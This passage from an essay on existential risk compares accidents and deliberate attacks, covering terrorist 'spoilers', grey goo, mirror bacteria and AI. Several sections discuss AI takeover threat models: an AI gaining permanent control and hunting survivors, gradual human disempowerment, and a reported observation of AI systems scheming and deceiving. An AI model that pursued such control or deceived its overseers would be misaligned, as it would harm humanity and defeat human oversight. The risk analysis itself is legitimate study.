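The first condition also seems too strict. The AI that Soares fears would kill people for their resources or to prevent competition, without having extinction as its objective. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story, nobody wants humanity dead, but people starve because solar panels for machines earn more than farms do. The story ends with most of the remaining people dying, so a strict critic could ask what kills the last few thousand.

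The RAND report itself describes one possible answer. A small population that survived a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people had survived to rebuild. An accident could kill most of humanity and an ordinary drought or epidemic could kill the rest, without anyone seeking extinction.

### Attacks that need another danger

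Terrorists are the most obvious human candidates for the bottom row of the example, since a few have had something close to an omnicidal motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge terrorists' chance of destroying humanity by how much motive and ability an attack would need and how much it would depend on circumstances. They find that a direct attack would require extraordinary ability. Even terrorists who obtained nuclear weapons couldn't plausibly get enough of them, so they would have to exploit states' arsenals, either by breaking into the systems that control the weapons or by tricking states into using them. Manipulating leaders into a war would probably work only if tensions were already high and the leaders reacted as the terrorists hoped. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore think success is extremely unlikely, though theoretically possible.

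In their "existential spoiler", a group would kill everyone by sabotaging protection against another danger, which requires neither a powerful weapon nor a direct attack. For example, if an asteroid were heading for Earth, one sympathizer inside NASA could delay the mission to deflect it.

A group that wanted to kill everyone by sabotaging the response to a disaster might never get the chance. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid between 1.1 and 2.3 kilometres wide, which Kallenborn and Ackerman consider large enough to destroy humanity, but they don't expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries, so sabotage today would achieve nothing. If an asteroid of that size threatened the Earth once every 500,000 years, the group would have about a one in 5,000 chance of seeing the opportunity in any given century. Slower dangers are even harder to exploit. If a bomb stopped a climate summit,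 for example, leaders could hold another one a few weeks later.

A spoiler, someone who removes protection against another danger, doesn't have to want extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine radical environmentalists who sabotage a project to cool the planet because they think it is harmful. They also describe a government that tries to protect people after a biological attack by severely restricting research, leaving scientists without the tools to stop a later natural pandemic. In both cases a second danger kills people, so nobody has to hunt down survivors. A mistake could remove the protection as effectively as sabotage could.

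### The argument over runaway replicators

A similar debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, began in the 1980s. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of chemicals first.

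People came to call this danger "grey goo". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers "global ecophagy" and defines it as the rapid, worldwide conversion of the natural environment into copies of self-replicating robots. It seemed a clear example of accidental destruction, since a single escaped machine might be enough to cause it.

The calculation leaves out that real replicators would need energy and the right materials wherever they went, and that they would have to spread faster than people could respond. A different argument, about why anyone would build them, changed the debate.

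In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom distinguished accidental from deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and was more concerned about deliberate misuse. Responsible engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, keep the machines in sealed containers, or make them depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, whereas an attacker would do the opposite. Bostrom added that the distinction could be less clear in practice, because engineers might not be able to be as careful as they could be in principle.

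In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory made of molecular machinery could be highly productive without containing anything able to move about or live off natural materials. They also argued that building a dangerous replicator would be very difficult and bring little reward, while weapons would be easier to make and attract more investment. ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology pioneer slays grey goo myth* quotes Drexler as saying that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators but that nobody could build them with the tools of the time. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway replicators had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition.

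Drexler wanted the technology to go ahead, so he had an interest in calming the public, but the argument is a good one and resembles the dependence argument. No ordinary goal requires a machine that escapes and consumes the countryside, so people with ordinary goals have no reason to build one. An accident is unlikely because someone would have to build such a machine deliberately.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring about AI, because people with ordinary goals have strong reasons to build the kind that could become dangerous. A manufacturer loses nothing by leaving out a replicator's ability to live in the wild, but AI companies compete to sell systems that can plan and act with little supervision. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to build more autonomous AI and have seen systems capable of scheming and deception.

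### Accidents that don't stop

A replicator released by accident could keep spreading without anyone guiding it, as a fire or an infection can. A disease that passes only between people may die out when the survivors are few and scattered. But the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria feared that the bacteria could also infect animals and plants, and might still be there when people came out of hiding to grow food.

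A few such accidents would change the result of the invented example. Suppose one accident in every hundred released a self-spreading process, and each release had a one in five chance of killing everyone. These releases would add 0.02 expected extinctions per 1,000 years, as many as the attacks meant to cause extinction. Whether such accidents are possible matters much more than how often laboratories have ordinary ones.

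An AI created by accident could also be the persistent adversary. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI that meets all four of his team's conditions, "perhaps even unintentionally". If that AI then killed everyone, it would meet RAND's requirement of intent, because it would have sought extinction. Yudkowsky's conclusion would also hold, because the AI's builders would have been mistaken about what they were making.

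The last three of the four conditions are abilities, and a single large advance in AI could supply them together, so all four could be much more likely to be met than if they were independent. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. If there were instead a 10% chance that one advance supplied all three abilities, and a 10% chance that the AI also had the fatal objective, the chance of all four would be 1%.

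The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, answered RAND on LessWrong. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans, and could even order some people to kill others. The scattered communities that RAND's team saw as an obstacle to extinction would then only delay it, provided that the AI had permanent control and no longer needed workers. The reply assumes that the AI could gain this control, which RAND's conditions make difficult.

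### Collapse without extinction

An existential catastrophe can leave people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore enough of civilization for a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

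Some argue that evidence for a disaster is not evidence that it would destroy civilization or kill everyone. A financial crash or a regional war doesn't imply the collapse of civilization, and the collapse of civilization doesn't imply extinction. To kill everyone, an AI failure would have to cause real damage, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it and then prevent recovery, and each step needs its own explanation. If there were five such steps and each had an even chance of following from the one before, only about 3% of initial failures would go through all five.

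Their formula for the last part of the sequence is

risk through catastrophe = *p*(1 − *Q*)

where *p* is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if one happens. With a *p* of 10% and a *Q* of 95%, the risk is 0.5%. Halving the chance of failing to recover reduces it as much as halving the chance of the catastrophe does. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either quantity, and they warn that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. A disaster that got past those institutions might already have damaged them.

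Counting permanent collapse can reverse the ranking in the invented example. Suppose that every disaster that leaves survivors has a one in 100 chance of ruining civilization for good, whatever caused it:

| Cause | Share of extinction risk | Share of risk of extinction or permanent collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 32% | 78% |
| Attack with a limited aim | 3% | 7% |
| Attack meant to kill everyone | 65% | 15% |

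If destroying the world includes permanently collapsing civilization, attackers who want extinction are no longer more likely than accidents to do it. Civilization could collapse permanently even if nobody hunted down the last survivors, so an attacker's persistence matters less. Accidents would also have ten times as many opportunities to cause a collapse as all attacks combined.

The figure of one in 100 is as uncertain as the others. A permanent collapse would also be very hard to recognize. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that hasn't recovered after a century, or several, might still do so later. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent would have to explain why later generations could never rebuild, and recovery would not require recreating today's technology or institutions.

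People might be permanently disempowered without a disaster. They could hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems were faster or more reliable, and each step could be reasonable by itself. The danger would come if people also lost the means to challenge those decisions or take them back. The formula for catastrophes leaves this out, so Sienicki and Sienicki add it as a separate term. In that case, no attacker would have sought the outcome, and the people who gave up control might have believed until very late that they could recover it.
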